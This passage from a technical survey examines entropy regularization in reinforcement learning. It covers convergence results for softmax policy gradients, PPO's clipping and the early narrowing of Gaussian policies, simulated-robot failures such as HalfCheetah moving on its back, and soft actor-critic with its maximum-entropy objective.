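in expected return, where |A| is the number of actions. With 18 actions, a discount factor of 0.99 and τ at 0.01, this comes to 2.9 points of discounted return. Lowering τ reduces the possible loss in proportion, but it also weakens the guarantee on speed.

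Mei and colleagues analyzed two ways around this conflict in one-step problems. One is a two-stage method that trains with entropy until the best action is also the most probable, then sets τ to zero. The best action's probability stays at or above 1/K throughout the second stage, so a bad initial policy does not slow that stage. But the second stage converges at the ordinary 1/t rate, and the proven bound on the first stage's length grows like e^(1/τ), which is about 22,000 at τ = 0.1 and about 3 × 10⁴³ at τ = 0.01. The right time to switch also depends on the difference between the best and second-best rewards, which is not known in advance, so Mei and colleagues suggest switching when the policy has almost stopped changing.

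Their other method lowers τ gradually, in proportion to 1/log t. They could not complete the proof for it, because their argument for fast convergence requires every action to keep some minimum probability, while reaching the true optimum requires the probabilities of all inferior actions to go to zero. They conjecture that the method can beat the 1/t rate in some cases, and their simulations support this. This schedule also uses the unknown difference between rewards, and its behaviour in problems with many steps remained open.

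In *Towards Principled, Practical Policy Gradient for Bandits and Tabular MDPs*, Lu, Aghaei and colleagues (2024) removed the need to know this difference by training in stages and halving τ after each one. Their proof that this method reaches the true optimum assumes that a constant governing the speed of convergence shrinks only as a power of τ. The constant that Mei and colleagues derived can shrink exponentially. Lu and colleagues believe this constant is too pessimistic, but they did not prove their own assumption.

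Lu and colleagues tested the method with exact gradients on random one-step problems with ten actions. In the hardest starting condition, the policy chose the worst action more than 99.99% of the time. A learner with τ fixed at 0.1 quickly escaped this bad start but stopped short of the optimum. The learner that halved τ also escaped, reached the optimum, and outperformed the learner without entropy. When all actions started out equally likely, halving τ did about as well as using no entropy. This fits the gridworld result, where entropy helped the runs that started badly. The method still has two settings, which they tuned on a separate set of problems.

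### Learning from samples

These advantages may not hold when the learner has to estimate the gradient. Entropy adds a difficulty of its own. Estimating future entropy from sampled actions means adding −τ log π(a) to the reward for each sampled action a, and this term grows without limit as the action becomes rarer. Ding and colleagues proved that the variance of their gradient estimates still stays bounded, because an action's probability falls faster than the square of its entropy reward grows.

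Their method uses large batches at first, when noise could carry the policy far from any good solution, and small batches once the policy is near the regularized optimum. It needs on the order of 1/ε² samples, apart from logarithmic factors, to come within ε of that optimum. They do not lower τ, so the bias remains. Lu and colleagues also point out that choosing the method's settings requires knowing the regularized optimum, the policy training is supposed to find.

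Lu and colleagues extended their halving method to sampled gradients and proved that it reaches the true optimum, again under their assumption about τ. In the most favourable case, it needs on the order of 1/ε³ updates. They also proved the same rate for a method without entropy, so their theory shows no gain in speed from entropy when gradients are sampled.

Neither analysis shows that entropy is a good guide to what the learner should try next. Mei and colleagues note that the exploration it encourages does not depend on what the learner does not yet know. If two actions have the same probability, the entropy term pushes their logits equally hard, even if the learner has tried one a thousand times and the other never.

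### Whether A3C climbs a fixed objective

Most of these results concern an objective in which a state's value includes future entropy. A3C leaves entropy out of its value estimates, which creates a separate problem in tasks with many steps. Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017), in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, write the function that A3C tries to increase at update k as

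ρ(π) + τ Σ νₖ(s) H(π in state s)

where ρ(π) is the average reward of the policy and νₖ(s) is how often the *current* policy visits state s. The reward term accounts for the way in which a change of policy alters the states it will visit. The entropy term treats those visits as fixed.

Suppose the policy starts to take an action more often, and that action leads to a part of the game where the policy is still very random. The policy then visits that part more, so the next update gives more weight to the entropy there, and the function being optimized changes between updates. Neu and colleagues conclude that the policy may never settle at a fixed point, or may settle early at a bad local optimum. They believe A3C does not converge in general, but they did not construct an example in which it fails. The problem cannot arise in one-step tasks, because there is only one state and its weight never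 changes.

Their alternative is to maximize reward plus entropy while letting the visit frequencies change along with the policy. Every local maximum of this objective is also a global maximum when the objective is written as a function of how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. Maximizing it repeatedly while weakening the regularization converges to the optimal policy.

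Neu and colleagues compared the two versions on a grid with rewards of 5, 50 and 200, where the largest reward was the farthest from the start. The agent learned the rules of the grid from 500 rounds of 500 samples each. No method reached even the reward of 50 when regularization was very strong, and all of them settled on the reward of 50 too early when it was very weak. At intermediate strengths, most methods occasionally found the route to 200, but one that kept both its coefficient and its uniform reference policy fixed never did.

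When regularization weakened over time for both objectives, the A3C-style one did about as well as the one with the convergence guarantee. Its theoretical flaw made no visible difference in this grid, although the agent computed each new policy from a learned model, whereas A3C takes small gradient steps.

### Assumptions that deep networks do not meet

The convergence proofs for softmax policy gradient assume a table with a separate logit for every action in every state, so an update in one state leaves the logits in all other states unchanged. A neural network uses the same parameters for many states, so making an action more likely in one state can make it less likely in another. The convergence rates depend on proofs that the best action's probability stays above some minimum. Those proofs do not cover this interference, so the proven rates do not carry over to neural networks.

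An Atari game normally does not meet the condition on starting states, and the learning rates in the proofs are far too small for practical use. For problems with many steps and no entropy bonus, Mei and colleagues use a learning rate of (1 − γ)³/8, which is about one ten-millionth when the discount factor γ is 0.99. Their exact gradients also require knowing all the rewards and how each action changes the state, whereas A3C uses only estimates of its advantages.

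The experiments of Ahmed and colleagues do not fill this gap, because their simulated robots used linear policies with at most a few hundred parameters. Their perturbation test also becomes less reliable as the number of parameters grows. In an artificial problem with 10,000 parameters, random perturbations missed the few directions that increased the objective. A deep network can have millions of parameters, so a solution that looks like a local maximum in such a test may still have a direction that improves it.

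## PPO in simulated robot control

Researchers have widely used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a policy-gradient method, to train neural networks to control simulated robots, including the MuJoCo robots on which Ahmed and colleagues tested their linear policies. PPO has an optional entropy bonus, but its designers left it out on these robots. The usual protection against premature convergence in PPO is to start with a fairly random policy and limit how far each round of training can move it.

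### The clipped objective

A3C discards each batch of experience after one update, whereas PPO reuses it. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) tested PPO on simulated robots in MuJoCo. In each round, the program collected 2,048 steps with the current policy, estimated the advantage of each action, and went through the data ten times in minibatches of 64, for a total of 320 updates. Reusing data this much with ordinary policy-gradient updates tends to wreck the policy, because the program keeps raising the probability of any action that happened to do well once.

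PPO therefore tracks the ratio r = π(a) / π_old(a), where π_old is the policy that collected the data. For each sampled action with advantage A, it maximizes

min( r A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With ε at 0.2, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2. Suppose the old policy chose an action with probability 0.10:

| Advantage | New probability | r | r A | Clipped term | Objective | Push from this sample |
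|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.11 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | up |
| +2 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | none |
| +2 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | up |
| −2 | 0.09 | 0.9 | −1.8 | −1.8 | −1.8 | down |
| −2 | 0.05 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −1.6 | −1.6 | none |
| −2 | 0.15 | 1.5 | −3.0 | −2.4 | −3.0 | down |

Raising the good action's probability above 0.12 or lowering the bad action's below 0.08 does not increase the objective further. If updates from other samples have moved a probability the wrong way, the unclipped term is smaller than the clipped one, so the program can still correct the mistake.

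The limits are proportional to each action's probability at the start of the round. In the earlier three-action example, clipping stops rewarding an increase in B's probability once it has gone from 0.01 to 0.012. A's limit would be 1.14, so its probability can go from 0.95 to 1 in a single round without reaching the limit. Clipping can thus hold back a rare good action without stopping a dominant one from becoming certain, and this difference has also mattered in training language models.

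### Where PPO used the bonus

PPO's full objective can include τH, the same entropy bonus as in A3C. For Atari, Schulman and colleagues set τ to 0.01, as Mnih and colleagues had done, and kept it constant while the learning rate and clipping range ε fell linearly to zero. They used no entropy bonus on seven MuJoCo tasks. They did not compare PPO with and without the bonus in either setting.

"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" compares PPO with and without clipping. Scores were scaled so that 0 was the random starting policy and 1 the best result on each task, then averaged over three runs per task. PPO scored 0.82 with the clipping parameter ε at 0.2, 0.76 at 0.1 and 0.70 at 0.3. Without clipping it scored −0.39, because the policy for HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, ended up far worse than it had started. The paper also tests a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence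 between the old and new policies, which measures how far apart their probability distributions are. The best score with this penalty was 0.74. None of these runs used an entropy bonus, so limiting how much the policy changed per round was enough to turn a failing learner into a good one.

For harder tasks, in which a 3D humanoid runs and steers, Schulman and colleagues set the randomness by hand. They lowered the standard deviation of the robot's actions steadily from about 0.50 to 0.20 during training, regardless of the rewards it received. An entropy bonus would have had no effect, because it acts only on that standard deviation.

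### How a Gaussian policy narrows too early

On most robot tasks, PPO learns both the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of its Gaussian policy. The entropy per action dimension is about log σ + 1.42, so halving σ lowers the entropy by 0.69, and the entropy is negative when σ is below about 0.24. When μ is near a peak in the reward, actions close to μ do better than average and actions far from it do worse. PPO then makes the close actions more likely and the far ones less likely, and both changes narrow the distribution.

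This is harmless at the best peak but not at a lower one. Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, demonstrated the problem with a single action a and the reward

r(a) = 1.1 exp(−1.2(a + 2)²) + 0.9 exp(−0.9(a − 1)²)

plus some noise. The better peak is at −2 and the worse one at +1. PPO started with μ = 0 and σ = 1, a common default, and settled on the worse peak.

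At the start, the exact gradient points towards the worse peak. That peak pulls μ to the right with a slope of 0.25, while the better one pulls it to the left with a slope of 0.21, because the worse peak is closer and covers more of the initial distribution. If σ starts at 2 instead, the pulls are 0.06 and 0.10 respectively, and μ initially moves towards the better peak.

Once μ has reached +1, the only actions that earn more than the top of the worse peak lie between about −2.4 and −1.6. Hsu and colleagues collected 512 actions per round, which gives these chances of finding one:

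| σ | Entropy | Chance per action | Expected frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.42 | 0.45% | about 2 per round |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 1 in 9 million | once in 18,000 rounds |
| 0.25 | 0.03 | 2 × 10⁻²⁵ | effectively never |

Two halvings of σ are therefore enough to remove the better peak from the data for good.

An entropy bonus resists this narrowing more steadily than it does in a softmax policy, because it pushes log σ upwards at the constant rate τ, however narrow the policy has become. But near the worse peak the expected reward falls by about 0.81σ², so the two effects balance at σ = √(τ/1.62). With τ at 0.01, σ settles at about 0.08, which leaves the better peak more than 30 standard deviations away. A bonus of this size can only help early on, by slowing the narrowing while the policy still samples actions near both peaks.

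Early narrowing also slows learning when the reward has only one peak. In *PPO-CMA*, Hämäläinen, Babadi and colleagues (2018) gave PPO a two-dimensional action with reward −|a|². If the policy has mean μ and the same standard deviation σ in both dimensions, the expected reward is −|μ|² − 2σ², so reducing σ raises it from the first update, even when μ is far from the optimum. PPO narrowed its policy too soon and then progressed slowly.

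Their alternative updates σ before μ. Suppose σ is 1, reward rises steadily to the right, and the program weights each better-than-average action by its advantage. The weighted actions have a standard deviation of 0.66 around their own mean but 1.41 around the old mean. Fitting σ around the old mean therefore widens the search in the direction of increasing reward, and σ shrinks only when the policy is close to a peak.

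Hämäläinen and colleagues compared the two methods on nine fairly simple control tasks. Their search for PPO's best settings included entropy weights from 0 to 0.15, and they report that this weight can be hard to tune. The new method still did clearly better than PPO on every task except balancing a pendulum. It differs from PPO in several ways, such as not using clipping, but the order of the updates mattered in itself. In a version without two of the method's other features, the score rose from 0.57 to 0.71 when σ was adjusted first, compared with 1 for the full method.

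### Failures under PPO's standard settings

A narrow Gaussian policy can also drift away from a good action it has already found. In another task from Hsu and colleagues, actions between −1.0 and −0.8 earned a reward of 1 and all others earned only noise. PPO's policy moved to that interval and narrowed quickly. After about ten rounds it drifted away, and the reward dropped.

The update to μ for a sampled action is proportional to (a − μ)/σ². For an action three standard deviations from the mean, this factor is 3 when σ is 1 and 60 when σ is 0.05. Unlike softmax updates, these updates grow as the policy narrows, so a single unusual action can move the policy out of the rewarding interval. Clipping does not prevent this, because every probability ratio is 1 at the start of a round and the first update is therefore an ordinary policy-gradient step, with its size set by the learning rate. If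 that step overshoots, clipping removes any gain in the objective from moving further but does not move the policy back. By then σ is so small that the policy can find the interval again only by luck.

The third failure occurs with discrete actions. Hsu and colleagues gave PPO a one-step problem with up to 100 actions, of which half earned 0, one earned 1 and the rest earned 0.5. With 100 actions, PPO got stuck on the mediocre actions, those earning 0.5, in about half of its runs. As in the three-action example, the mediocre actions initially earn more than the average reward of about 0.26. The best action appears about five times in the first 512 samples, but 72% of minibatches of 32 don't include it, and updates on those minibatches favour the mediocre actions.

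Hsu and colleagues used a high learning rate of 0.1 so that failures would appear quickly. Reducing it to 0.001 helped, but 15% of runs still failed. All 20 runs succeeded when they replaced clipping with a KL penalty. An exact update under this penalty multiplies each action's probability by a factor proportional to exp(A/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. At β = 1, the best action's probability relative to each mediocre action's grows by 65% every round. Clipping stops rewarding increases beyond 20% for both actions, so it discards much of the information about which one is better.

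With 1,000 actions, even the penalty found the best one in only about 30% of runs, compared with less than 10% for clipping.

For continuous actions, the researchers replaced the Gaussian with a Beta distribution, which covers a fixed interval and can start out almost uniform. This solved both the two-peak and narrow-reward-interval problems. The Beta distribution would still fail if a very narrow range of the best actions lay next to a wide range of fairly good ones. On the MuJoCo humanoid, it doubled the reward after a million steps.

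These problems are artificial, and Hsu and colleagues explain why the failures don't show up in standard benchmarks. Atari games have too few actions for the third failure to appear. When they plotted reward against the first action on MuJoCo tasks, most of the curves were smooth, with a single peak inside the permitted range. However, a gait consists of many actions in sequence, so there could still be several locally optimal ways of moving.

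### The HalfCheetah that moves on its back

HalfCheetah is a simulated robot with six motors that moves in a vertical plane. In the version that *GEP-PG* (2018) describes, the reward is its forward speed minus a small penalty for effort, and every episode lasts 1,000 steps. Falling does not end the episode, so a robot on its back can keep earning reward by pushing itself along.

Plappert, Houthooft and colleagues (2017) report this behavior in *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration*, where the robot flipped over and wiggled forward on its back. They trained it with DDPG, which learns a deterministic policy and explores by adding noise, so this is not a case of PPO narrowing its own distribution. The robot got stuck on its back whether they used no noise, independent noise at each step, or noise that changed gradually from step to step.

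The simulated robot no longer got stuck on its back when the researchers added the noise to the network's parameters instead, once per episode. It still flipped over at first, but it soon found a better behaviour and earned much higher returns. That behaviour scored higher under the same reward, so lying upside down was a true local optimum, unlike the boat's circling in Coast Runners.

Plappert and colleagues scaled the parameter noise to change the actions about as much as the independent noise did, so the two differed in how consistent they were. Independent noise makes the wiggling less regular, but a robot on its back probably needs a coordinated series of movements to get up and run. A perturbed network responds to the same situation in the same way throughout an episode, which makes such a series more likely. This is a reason to doubt that an entropy bonus would be enough here, because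 it would increase σ, which only adds more independent noise.

Another remedy is to change the reward so that the behaviour is less attractive from the start. *FlowOpt Policy* (2026) uses a version of HalfCheetah with a penalty for flipping over. Plappert and colleagues found that DDPG learned good policies on most of the other robots even without noise, which they attributed to rewards that guide the learner at every step.

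### What entropy added in a large comparison

Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) ran the broadest test of the entropy bonus on these robots in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*. They trained more than 250,000 agents on Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid while varying over 50 design choices. They used about 60,000 of these agents to compare regularizers. Some agents had a fixed entropy bonus or a fixed penalty on the KL divergence from the previous policy or from a standard Gaussian. Others had a constraint, such as a minimum entropy, enforced by adjusting the coefficient automatically, as soft actor-critic also does.

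No regularizer helped significantly on four of the five robots. On HalfCheetah, the fifth, all the constraints helped, and the entropy constraint helped most. The gain seems to have been large. The 95th-percentile score across configurations was 1,870, compared with 1,124 in a separate experiment that varied the optimizer and used no regularizer. On each of the other robots, the two figures differed by less than 10%.

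The required minimum entropy hardly affected the result. Andrychowicz and colleagues concluded that the benefit probably came from the penalty's initial strength, before the program adjusted it. The coefficient began at 1, while the largest fixed entropy bonus they tried was 0.003. Constraints that only limited how far the policy moved in each round also helped, so the gain was not specific to entropy. The experiment measured returns, not gaits, so it doesn't show whether the strong early penalty kept HalfCheetah from ending up on its back.

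The result also does not fit well with that of Ahmed and colleagues, who found that more randomness helped on Hopper and Walker but did not improve the final reward on HalfCheetah. Part of the difference may come from the starting point, though this does not explain HalfCheetah. Their poor policies on Hopper and Walker had σ fixed at 0.1, whereas the agents in the regularizer experiment started with σ at 1 and so already had the randomness that those two robots seem to need.

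Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest that a well-chosen initial policy explores enough to make an entropy bonus redundant. Shrinking the initial weights of the network's last layer, so that the robot's first actions centred on zero in every state, improved Humanoid's score by 66%. The initial σ also had a large effect. The best value was 0.5, which is less random than the usual 1, on every robot except Hopper, where a higher value worked better. The motors accept commands between −1 and 1. With μ at zero, 32% of the draws fall outside that range when σ is 1, compared with 5% when σ is 0.5, so much of the extra entropy produces only full-strength commands.

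The size of the updates also mattered. The learning rate had a very strong effect, and 0.0003 worked well on all five robots. PPO's clipped objective beat the alternatives on four of them and was among the best on HalfCheetah. The plain policy gradient did worse on all five.

The scoring was somewhat unfavourable to entropy bonuses. It averaged performance over one or two million training steps, so a bonus that slowed learning at first but prevented a bad outcome later would get little credit. The researchers also kept sampling actions from the policy during evaluation, so noisy actions directly reduced the measured reward. The largest fixed bonus was less than a third of the one used on Atari, so stronger fixed bonuses remain untested here.

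Even so, the case for a routine entropy bonus on these robots is weak. Only HalfCheetah clearly gained from regularization, and the gain came from regularizing strongly early in training. On the other four, a well-chosen initial policy, a suitable learning rate and clipping were enough. The two-peak task shows that a larger initial σ is worthwhile when the policy would otherwise rarely sample a better action at the start, because the program has to find that action before σ shrinks.

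## Soft actor-critic and entropy as part of the objective

A3C and PPO can reward a policy for being random in the states it visits. Soft actor-critic (SAC), another method for training simulated robots, also gives an action credit for leading to states where the policy can stay random. Researchers call this approach maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. The policy maximizes the expected value of

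Σ γᵗ [ r(sₜ, aₜ) + τ H(π in state sₜ) ]

where the sum runs over all time steps t. Researchers often call the entropy coefficient τ the temperature in this setting. As τ approaches zero, the sum becomes the ordinary objective.

*Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) traces the maximum-entropy framework to Ziebart and colleagues, who applied it in 2008 to inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. In 2017, Haarnoja and others introduced soft Q-learning, which extended the framework to deep networks with continuous actions. Soft Q-learning learned the values of the best maximum-entropy policy directly and trained a second network to sample actions from that policy. Its convergence depended on how accurately the second network sampled them. SAC replaced this sampling network with an ordinary policy, which it alternately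 evaluates and improves.

### The soft value function

Let Q(s, a) be the expected return after taking action a in state s, now including entropy in later states. The soft value of a state is

V(s) = Σ π(a) [ Q(s, a) − τ log π(a) ]

This is the average of Q over the policy's actions plus τ times the policy's entropy in that state. Q in turn depends on the soft value of the next state, s′:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

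This second equation is the soft Bellman backup. For a fixed policy and a finite set of actions, applying it repeatedly to any initial guess for Q gives the correct soft values.

The best policy for a given Q follows from maximizing V(s) while keeping the sum of the probabilities at one. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another must not change V, which requires Q(s, a) − τ log π(a) to be the same for every action. Therefore

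π(a) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Z, with Z = Σ exp(Q(s, b)/τ)

In a one-step problem, this is the exp(r/τ) formula from the discussion of A3C. Substituting it into the definition of V gives

V(s) = τ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/τ)

This expression is a "soft" maximum. It is never below the highest Q and exceeds it by at most τ log|A|, a bound it reaches when all |A| actions have the same Q. A policy's soft value is below this maximum by τ times the policy's KL divergence from the best policy, so improving the policy amounts to reducing that divergence.

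Haarnoja and colleagues proved that alternating between the soft Bellman backup and this improvement step converges to the best policy in the chosen class, such as Gaussians. The proof assumes a table of values and a finite number of actions, so it does not cover the neural networks and continuous actions that SAC uses.

### A choice between one good action and four

A two-step problem shows how this differs from an entropy bonus. Suppose the first action earns nothing and leads to one of two states, each with four possible actions. In the narrow state, one action earns 1 and the other three earn 0. In the open state, every action earns 0.95. There is no discounting, and τ is 0.1.

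| Method | Value of narrow state | Value of open state | Probability of choosing open state | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No entropy term | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0% | 1.00 |
| Entropy bonus | 1.00 | 0.95 | 38% | 0.98 |
| Maximum entropy | 1.00 | 1.09 | 71% | 0.96 |

With an entropy bonus, the first choice is somewhat random but still favours the narrow state, because the values contain only rewards. In the maximum-entropy version, the open state gains 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14, because the policy can choose freely among four good actions there. This outweighs the 0.05 difference in reward, so the policy favours the open state, as it does whenever τ is above about 0.036.

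### How soft actor-critic learns

SAC has a stochastic policy (the actor) and two networks that estimate Q (the critics). It stores its experience in a replay buffer, which holds up to a million steps. The standard version repeats the following cycle:

1. It samples an action from the policy and stores the state, action, reward and next state in the buffer.
2. It draws 256 stored steps at random.
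3. It samples a new action a′ from the current policy in each next state s′, and moves both critics towards r + γ [ Q(s′, a′) − τ log π(a′) ].
4. It updates the policy to reduce the average of τ log π(a) − Q(s, a), using newly sampled actions in the stored states.

The target in step 3 is a one-sample estimate of the soft Bellman backup. It remains valid for old data because the reward and next state do not depend on which policy chose the original action. The next action does depend on the policy, so SAC samples it from the current one. PPO's advantage estimates add up rewards from several consecutive actions, so PPO has to discard its data after each round.

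Step 4 reduces the KL divergence between the policy and exp(Q/τ)/Z. SAC writes each action as a fixed function of the policy's mean, its standard deviation and a random number, so it can calculate how a small change in the action would change Q. REINFORCE uses only how well the sampled action did, whereas SAC also estimates which nearby actions would do better.

SAC uses the lower of the two critics' estimates in both updates because, with a single critic, the policy tends to move towards actions whose value the critic has overestimated. The targets in step 3 come from copies of the critics that move 0.5% of the way towards the current critics after each update.

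The actor usually samples from a Gaussian and applies the tanh function to keep actions between −1 and 1. Haarnoja and colleagues list as an advantage of the maximum-entropy objective that the policy can keep several near-optimal behaviours. A single Gaussian can do this only to a limited extent, because if two good actions lie far apart with bad ones between them, it cannot cover both without also sampling the bad ones.

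### Adjusting the entropy coefficient automatically

The original version of SAC kept τ fixed and set the balance between reward and entropy by multiplying the rewards by a constant. Haarnoja and colleagues used 5 for Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant, and 10 and 20 for two humanoids. When they varied the constant on Ant, small values left the policy almost uniformly random, and it failed to learn from the reward. With large values, which gave entropy too little weight, the policy learned quickly at first but converged prematurely, becoming nearly deterministic and getting stuck in poor local optima.

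Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, removed the need to tune this constant for each task. They changed the problem to maximizing reward while keeping average entropy at or above a target H̄. The standard way to handle such a constraint is to attach a price to violating it, and here the price is τ. For a given τ, the policy maximizes reward plus τ(H − H̄), while τ itself moves to minimize

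J(τ) = τ (H − H̄)

A gradient step with learning rate η gives the dual update

τ ← τ − η (H − H̄), with τ ≥ 0

τ falls when the policy is more random than the target, so that reward counts for more, and rises when the policy is less random. The theory behind this update assumes that the problem is convex and that the policy is fully optimized before each change to τ. SAC instead alternates single steps on the policy and τ, and using neural networks makes the problem non-convex, but Haarnoja and colleagues found that the method worked in practice.

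The target entropy is minus the number of action dimensions, or −6 for HalfCheetah's six motors. An entropy of −1 per motor corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.09 when the mean is near the middle of the range. This is about as narrow as the policies that did poorly on Hopper and Walker in Ahmed and colleagues' experiments, but SAC usually starts out much more random. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, note that the official code starts τ at 1 and that τ typically falls to a small value during training. Andrychowicz and colleagues had also attributed their gains on HalfCheetah to a strong penalty early in training.

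The constraint applies to the average entropy over states, so the policy can be precise where one action is clearly best and more random elsewhere. For this reason, Haarnoja and colleagues considered a fixed entropy in every state a poor solution.

### Benchmark results

Both SAC papers compare SAC with other methods on six simulated robot tasks, running each method with five random seeds. SAC did about as well as the others on the easier tasks, and learned faster and reached higher returns on the harder ones. The deterministic method DDPG, which also reuses old data, made no progress on Ant or either humanoid. PPO learned more slowly than SAC because it needed large batches of new data. Soft Q-learning learned every task, but more slowly than SAC and with lower final returns. Adjusting τ automatically worked well on all six tasks.

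Haarnoja and colleagues also trained physical robots without a simulator first. The four-legged Minitaur learned to walk in about 400 attempts of up to 500 steps each, or roughly two hours. A three-fingered hand learned to turn a valve in 20 hours from camera images. When the program received the valve's position directly, learning took 3 hours, compared with 7.4 hours in earlier work with PPO.

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of entropy, because SAC differs from PPO and DDPG in several ways. Haarnoja and colleagues therefore built a deterministic version of SAC with no entropy terms and a fixed amount of exploration noise. They trained it and the standard stochastic version on the harder humanoid, which has 21 action dimensions, with five seeds each. Performance varied widely across the deterministic runs and much less across the stochastic ones.

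But on the other five tasks, the deterministic version performed about as well as SAC. It was essentially DDPG with two critics and a different way of updating the target networks, yet it learned Ant and both humanoids, where DDPG had made no progress. Most of SAC's advantage over DDPG on Ant and the easier humanoid therefore seems to come from something other than entropy. The paired critics are a likely cause. TD3, a deterministic method other researchers developed at the same time, also improved greatly on DDPG with two critics and other changes. On these benchmarks, the best evidence for entropy is SAC's consistency across seeds on one difficult task.

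### Entropy in the policy update and in the values

SAC uses entropy in the policy update, where it keeps the action distribution from narrowing too early, and in the critics' targets, where it raises the value of states in which the policy is random. Yu and colleagues tested whether the critics' targets need entropy by removing it there and keeping it in the policy update. Their version, SACLite, uses entropy much as A3C does.

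They first identified a problem in tasks that can end early. The objective adds entropy at every step until the episode ends, so positive entropy rewards prolonging the episode. They demonstrated this with a chain of five positions. The agent received a reward of −0.05 per step until it reached the right-hand end, where the episode finished. Actions ranged from −1 to 1, and only those above 0.8 moved the agent to the right.

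A uniformly random policy on this range has an entropy of log 2, or 0.69. With τ at 0.2, entropy adds 0.14 per step, so the 0.05 penalty becomes a net gain of 0.09. At a discount factor of 0.99, continuing forever at that rate is worth about 9, while finishing is worth 0. SAC with a fixed τ hardly ever reached the end, but SACLite learned the task. SAC with automatic adjustment of τ also learned it, but more slowly, because τ first had to fall far enough for finishing to be worth more than continuing.

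The same thing happened with a simulated two-legged walker, which could earn 300 points for covering the whole course and lost 100 if it fell. Trained with SAC, it learned to do the splits and stay where it was. This avoided a fall and prolonged the episode, so the walker kept collecting entropy rewards. The behaviour began after about a million steps, and SAC was still performing poorly at two million, even though τ had become very small. With SACLite, the walker quickly abandoned the splits.

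Once a policy is near SAC's usual entropy target, its entropy is negative and the incentive reverses. Hopper has three motors, so its target is −3, and at τ = 0.1 the entropy term subtracts 0.3 from the reward at each step. This gives the robot a small incentive to fall and end the episode.

If the episode never ends, adding the same amount to the reward at every step does not change which policy is best. On an endless version of the chain, SAC and SACLite performed equally well. But on two robot-arm tasks without early endings, pushing a box and picking one up, SAC still did much worse than SACLite. Subtracting the running average of the entropy reward fixed SAC's performance on the pushing task, which suggests that the critics had been adjusting too slowly as that average changed. It only partly helped with picking up the box, so there the entropy reward probably also led the policy to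 favor entropy over the task.

Yu and colleagues compared the methods on 26 tasks, with nine seeds each. On Hopper, Ant, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, where Haarnoja and colleagues had tested SAC, SAC and SACLite had very similar learning curves. Of eight tasks from another benchmark, SACLite did much better than SAC on three and about the same on five. These results support keeping entropy in the policy update but give little reason to count future entropy as reward.

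### Tasks that need precise actions

The preference for states with many acceptable actions can also make SAC learn the wrong behaviour. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives an example in which a negative first action leads to a good state and a positive one leads to a bad state. In the good state, actions between −0.1 and 0.1 earn 1 and all others earn −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1. The best policy goes to the good state and then chooses an action between −0.1 and 0.1.

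With τ at 1, the entropy term heavily penalizes precision. A policy spread evenly over the safe interval, which is 0.2 wide, has an entropy of log 0.2, or −1.61, so the good state is worth 1 − 1.61 = −0.61. In the bad state, the policy can spread over the whole range, with an entropy of 0.69, so that state is worth −1 + 0.69 = −0.31. The exact maximum-entropy policy goes to the bad state about 57% of the time. SAC's Gaussian policy went there almost every time, while PPO without an entropy bonus learned to go to the good state.

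More data would not correct this, because the policy is pursuing its stated objective. Lowering τ below about 0.87 would, because the good state in this example then has the higher soft value. However, Zhang and colleagues proved that similar traps exist at any positive τ. They take an arbitrary problem and insert an extra state between a chosen state and each of its successors. Some actions in the extra state lead to the original successor, and the rest end the episode. By adjusting the range of each kind of action and the reward for ending the episode, they can make the maximum-entropy policy in the chosen state arbitrarily bad without changing the policy that earns the most reward. The theorem does not show how often such structures occur in real tasks.

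Their experiments suggest that some control tasks do have this structure. They compared SAC, with τ fixed at 0.2, and PPO, with no entropy bonus, on six tasks with five seeds each:

| Task | Better method |
|---|---|
| Steering a vehicle along a path at high speed | PPO |
| Flying a quadrotor by setting each rotor's speed | PPO |
| Walking with a small four-legged robot | PPO |
| Balancing a two-link arm upright | SAC |
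| Getting round a wall to a goal | SAC |
| Hopper | SAC |

SAC learned to fly a simplified quadrotor with two of its rotors fixed, but it always failed when it had to control all four. When τ was adjusted automatically, SAC improved on some of the three tasks where PPO had done better, but it did not overtake PPO on any of them.

PPO and SAC differ in more than entropy, so Zhang and colleagues also trained a second set of critics on SAC's own data with the entropy terms removed. In one state where the vehicle was about to leave its path, SAC's critics gave higher values to actions that took it further off course, while the critics without entropy gave the highest values to a small range of actions that would bring it back. SAC's data was therefore sufficient to identify the right actions, but the entropy terms obscured them. When the researchers changed SAC to use the values without entropy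 wherever the two sets of critics disagreed strongly, it corrected most of the errors on the vehicle and the quadrotor. They intended this change only as a test of the explanation, because comparing the critics across all possible actions is impractical when there are many motors.

The wall task shows the opposite failure. The agent earned reward for moving closer to the goal, so PPO moved towards the wall in front of it. Its standard deviation then shrank until it no longer tried the larger sideways moves that would have taken it past the wall. SAC kept trying a wider range of actions and got round it. On Hopper, SAC also favoured leaning further forward than its current reward estimates justified, which was risky but eventually led to a better gait. Whether the entropy term helps therefore depends on what follows a less precise action. Such actions led to higher rewards on Hopper, but the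 vehicle could not recover from them.

### Robustness to changes in the environment

Leaving several good actions available could also help a policy cope with changes after training. In the two-step example, the policy would get almost no reward in the narrow state if the rewarding action stopped working, but it would lose only a quarter of its reward in the open state if one of the four actions did.

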